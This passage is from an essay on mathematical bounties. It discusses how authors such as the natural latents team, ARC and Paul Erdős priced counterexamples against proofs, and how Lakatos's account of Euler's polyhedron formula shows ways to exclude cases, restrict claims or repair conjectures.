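| Latent | Remaining dependence | Sum of redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals X 1% of the time | 0.5257 | 0.0047 | 0.5304 |
| Blank label | 0.5310 | 0 | 0.5310 |
| Copy of X | 0 | 0.4690 | 0.4690 |

The blank label leaves 0.0053 bits too much dependence, so the contributor's version excludes it. Every other deterministic label has redundancy errors that total at least 0.469 bits. The four possible results (00, 01, 11 and 10) can be placed at the corners of a square so that neighbours share a value of X or a value of Y. If a label differs between two neighbours, someone who knows only the shared value is unsure of the label, which adds half of 0.469 bits to the total. Any deterministic label other than the blank one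 must change at least twice around the square, so its total is at least 0.469 bits, which is exactly the total for a copy of X.

The deterministic latent therefore has an error of 0.469 bits, which is 100 times (1/λ) the stochastic latent's 0.00469 bits. With λ = 0.001 the ratio is 1,000, and it grows without limit as λ approaches zero, so this family of counterexamples refutes the contributor's version for every constant.

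The counterexample doesn't refute the version that sums the errors. The stochastic latent's total, 0.5304, is a weighted average of the other two totals, with 99% of the weight on the blank label and 1% on the copy of X. An average can't be lower than both of the numbers averaged, so whatever q and λ are, either the blank label or the copy does at least as well as the stochastic latent, and a constant of 1 is enough for this family.

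The counterexample also depends on the exact limit. If the deterministic latent may leave twice as much dependence as the stochastic one, the blank label qualifies whenever X is revealed at most half the time, and the ratio is below 2 when X is revealed more often. Even allowing an extra 0.01 bits keeps the ratio below about 53 when q is 0.1. As the comment explained, a stochastic latent can use a random draw to switch between two deterministic ones, and a deterministic latent cannot. This difference makes the counterexample work when the limit is exactly equal dependence.

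A reader who didn't understand the argument passed on a counterexample from an AI model. A few lines of arithmetic were enough to check it, and the contributor agreed at once that the stronger version was false. But the counterexample only slightly changed the plans of the contributor, who was already considering a weaker version that still seemed cleaner than the sum.

### What a refutation is worth to the author

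The author of a bounty usually wants to know whether any useful version of the conjecture is true. A refutation of the exact wording may be certain and still leave that question almost where it was. The counterexamples to the various natural latents claims differ greatly in this respect:

| Counterexample | What it refutes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Circle of 30 points | A constant of 2 for the sum of errors | A constant of 7, which has a proof |
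| Bit revealed with probability λ | Every constant, if the dependence may not increase at all | The sum version, and versions with a little slack |
| String that is sometimes erased | Every fixed constant for maximal redunds | A weaker bound that still shrinks to zero with ε |
| Many noisy coins, with the argument completed | Every bound for maximal redunds that shrinks to zero with ε | Versions with a looser standard or fewer variables |

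The natural latents terms tied any payment for a counterexample to how much hope it destroyed, so the payment should generally rise from the top of the table to the bottom, and the noisy bit would deserve little. This is reasonable for the authors, because if they had paid $500 for the noisy bit, they would have needed another $500 for a proof of the version they really wanted. But a solver with a correct counterexample cannot predict the payment, because it depends on which other versions the authors would still find useful.

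ARC avoided this uncertainty by paying equally for a negative answer to its matrix questions. That answer was a lower bound, which has to cover every possible algorithm, so it is as hard to check as any other proof but more likely to settle the question than a counterexample. Still, a proof that no algorithm could achieve the logarithmic dependence on precision would have left open the version that allowed a slower algorithm, and ARC would have owed the full sum. When Christiano weakened the question, he wrote that a lower bound was "still fair game", but he did not say whether it had to cover the original version or the weaker one.

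Bagchi and Stavrianos received $500 for an inconclusive argument, while no payment is recorded for either redund counterexample. The comparison is imperfect because the redund authors may not have ruled yet. Still, it fits the idea that authors pay for work that changes their plans and value certainty alone less.

#### Erdős's prices

The mathematician Paul Erdős offered cash for many of his own problems and often set the prize for a negative answer in advance, though not always in the same way. In 1981, he recalled offering $1,000 for a proof or disproof of a conjecture about arithmetic progressions, and offered $250 on the same terms for another problem.

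He and Miklós Simonovits also made a conjecture about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. They proposed a rule for which small graphs must appear in any large graph of n points once it has many more than n^1.5 lines. According to *Turán number for graphs with subgraphs of minimum degree > 2*, the offer was $250 for a proof and $100 for a counterexample. Erdős later offered $500 for a counterexample, as *Problem #113* records, and Oliver Janzer found one. This counterexample is harder to check than 9, because a reader has to follow a proof that Janzer's small graphs appear in every sufficiently large graph with enough lines.

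Erdős and John Gimbel asked whether the gap between the chromatic and cochromatic numbers of a random graph almost always grows without limit as the graph gets larger. The chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed if joined points must have different colours. The cochromatic number also allows a colour whose points are all joined to one another. Heckel (2024) recounts in *The difference between the chromatic and the cochromatic number of a random graph* that Erdős offered $100 for "yes" and $1,000 for "no". Erdős later told Gimbel that $1,000 was perhaps too much.

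Erdős presumably offered more for the answer he didn't expect. A review by Tomescu describes a similar offer, in which the prize fell to $100 if an equality that Erdős was sure of held. A larger prize for the unexpected answer gives people a reason to test a conjecture that everyone believes. If a solver is 90% sure that the answer is "yes" and thinks both answers would be equally hard to establish, $100 for "yes" is worth $90 on average and $1,000 for "no" is worth $100. Under the natural latents terms, the same solver might expect a quarter of the $500 for a counterexample. The proof would then be worth $450 on average and the counterexample $12.50, so the solver would have little reason to look for a counterexample.

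A fixed price can still reward the wrong thing. Heckel proved that the answer is "yes" for roughly 95% of values of n. Read literally, the answer to the question would still be "no" if the gap failed to grow for some of the remaining values. Showing this could earn someone ten times the price of a full positive answer while barely changing the general picture.

### Excluding, restricting and repairing

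Once a counterexample appears, an author can abandon the conjecture or change it. Lakatos examined the possible changes through the formula V − E + F = 2, which Leonhard Euler proposed for the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a polyhedron. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In Lakatos's imaginary classroom, a teacher presents a nineteenth-century proof. He removes one face, stretches the rest flat as if it were rubber, divides the flat map into triangles, and takes the triangles away one at a time while keeping track of V − E + F. A pupil then offers a counterexample, a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A picture frame is another counterexample, and it gives 0.

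#### Excluding the case

One pupil refuses to accept that the hollow cube is a polyhedron, arguing that a polyhedron is a surface and so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other. Lakatos called this response monster-barring. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (Baskent, 2012) describes the excluded objects as ones nobody had in mind when stating the conjecture, which is the best justification for excluding them. But each new monster requires a new definition. The mathematician Ernest de Jonquières used a condition about flat cross-sections to exclude the picture frame, and Lakatos noted that it also excluded some polyhedra without tunnels. One could even define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula, which would rule out every counterexample but make the formula true by definition.

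Excluding a case is honest when it corrects a mistake that nobody relied on and the author announces the correction. ARC did this when it added the known diagonal to its first matrix question. The examples that prompted the change showed a fault in the wording, but they did not solve the problem or make it easier, so their finders had no strong claim to the $5,000.

An author who changes the meaning of a term and insists that it always had the new meaning deprives a solver of credit. Lakatos's teacher is tempted to do this after a pupil finds fault with the proof, but refuses to make "surreptitious changes in my position" by starting sentences with "I meant". The redund bounty asked about "any two random variables". If the people offering it had replied that a thousand noisy coins were not the kind of variable they meant, they would have changed the question after someone had answered it.

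#### Restricting the claim

Another pupil accepts the hollow cube and the picture frame as exceptions, and limits the formula to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. More exceptions turn up, so the pupil retreats to convex polyhedra, which have no dents. The teacher objects that the list of exceptions may never be complete and that the retreat may go too far. It does go too far, because a cube with a pyramid-shaped dent in place of its top face is not convex but still satisfies the formula. It has 9 corners, 16 edges and 9 faces, and 9 − 16 + 9 = 2.

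Restricting a claim means accepting that the original was false, so it is usually fairer than monster-barring. The solver has answered the original question, and the restricted claim is a new problem, which is how the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules treat it. The solver loses out if the author edits the problem and then judges the counterexample against the new wording. If the redund authors had adopted the suggested limit to sparse, hierarchical variables, they would still have needed to rule on the original conjecture and give some credit for the suggestion.

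#### Adding the failed assumption

The teacher instead finds the step of the proof that fails and makes it a condition of the theorem. A picture frame with one face removed cannot be stretched flat, so the theorem now covers only polyhedra that can be stretched flat once a face is removed. A pupil then places a small cube on top of a larger one, which gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. This shape can be stretched flat, but the face around the small cube is a ring, and a single cut from its inner edge to its outer edge doesn't divide it in two. The proof assumed that a cut across a face always divides it, so the teacher makes that the second condition. Unlike the retreat to convex polyhedra, these conditions come from the proof, and they still allow the dented cube.

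The same method works on the redund conjecture. Many noisy coins have no good natural latent, so suppose the conjecture is limited to pairs that do have one, with a total error of at most ε. Lorell's theorem, with the later constant of 7, then gives a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 7ε. Given that latent, the two variables share almost no other information, so any other redund can contain little beyond it. By the inequalities for conditional mutual information, the latent misses at most 9ε of the information in any redund whose own error is at most ε, so it is a maximal redund.

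This repaired version is true but much narrower. It uses the first natural latents conjecture, so it can no longer help prove that conjecture, and it doesn't apply to pairs without a good natural latent.

The most useful response to a counterexample is to add to the theorem the assumption that the counterexample violates. This response also uses the most of the finder's work, since their discovery becomes part of the theorem. An author who publishes the repaired theorem should therefore credit the finder, even if the bounty pays only for a proof.

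Lorell's change from KL divergence to Jensen–Shannon divergence resembles another response in Lakatos's account, reinterpreting the counterexample. A star-shaped solid gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 if its faces are 12 stars, but 32 − 90 + 60 = 2 if they are 60 triangles. Lorell similarly kept the distributions that had broken the lemma but measured their errors differently. This was an honest repair because Lorell presented the result as a new lemma with a different measure and did not suggest that the old lemma had been right.

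The changes to Euler's formula turned out to be worthwhile. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) notes that the formula picks out the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere, a class that mathematicians had good reason to study. But a bounty sponsor who moves to a better question still owes whatever was due for answering the original one.

#### Who saw it first

An author may also say that a counterexample is correct but not new. Simon Lhuilier published the hollow cube and the picture frame in 1812–13. The journal's editor, Joseph Gergonne, added notes saying that he had already known of both, though he admitted that the cube on top of a cube was new to him. His claim may have been true, but readers had only his word for it. The same problem arises when an author-judge pays only for ideas they had not considered, as ARC did for the higher ELK prizes.

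Publishing a counterexample did not guarantee that people would notice it, either. Lakatos describes how Johann Hessel rediscovered some of Lhuilier's exceptions 20 years later, learned of the earlier paper, and decided to publish anyway because recent authors were still ignoring the exceptions. One of those authors was August Crelle, the editor of the journal to which Hessel had submitted his paper. Crelle's textbook gave a proof that the formula held for all polyhedra.

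### The case for the author's discretion

One prospective solver of the redund bounty accepted the uncertainty. In a comment on *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, the solver acknowledged that the word "reasonable" left the authors some freedom, but found the question concrete and small compared with requests for a theory of some broad subject. This is a fair point about the proof half of the offer, where the authors had named error bounds they would accept, but it applies less well to counterexamples, for which they gave no figure.

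A stronger defence of discretion is that a fixed price would encourage people to search for slips in wording. The noisy-bit counterexample takes only a few lines, and a small change in the wording could avoid it. If the contributor had promised $500 for any refutation, that counterexample would have earned the money. An author with a limited budget might offer nothing for counterexamples, or wait until the wording was perfect before posting the problem. Discretion lets people publish conjectures while they are still working out what they mean, which is often when outside help is most useful.

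Discretion can also help a solver whose result falls just short. Erdős offered $500 for the "happy ending" problem, which asks how many scattered points are needed to guarantee a convex polygon with a given number of corners. Erdős died in 1996, and the mathematician Ronald Graham looked after the prizes. Quanta Magazine (2017) reported that Graham wanted to reward a new result that came very close to the conjecture, but the prize required a full proof. *Cash for Math*, the same article in Nautilus, describes his difficulty as knowing where to draw the line. Someone who set a prize and is still alive can at least say which near misses are useful.

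Lakatos's teacher observes that most mathematicians are especially bad at improving their own conjectures by refuting them, which is a reason to doubt that authors will use this freedom well. Wentworth and Lorell's record is mixed, since they accepted the flaw in their lemma but did not publicly answer either redund counterexample.

A bounty can guarantee some payment and still leave the full amount to the authors' discretion. The redund authors could have promised $50 for the first correct counterexample to the exact wording, and up to $450 more at their discretion, depending on what it ruled out. A mistake in the wording would then have cost them little, and Pochuev would have had a definite sum to claim. An author can also raise such a prize later, as Erdős did from $100 to $500, without making anyone already working on the problem worse off.
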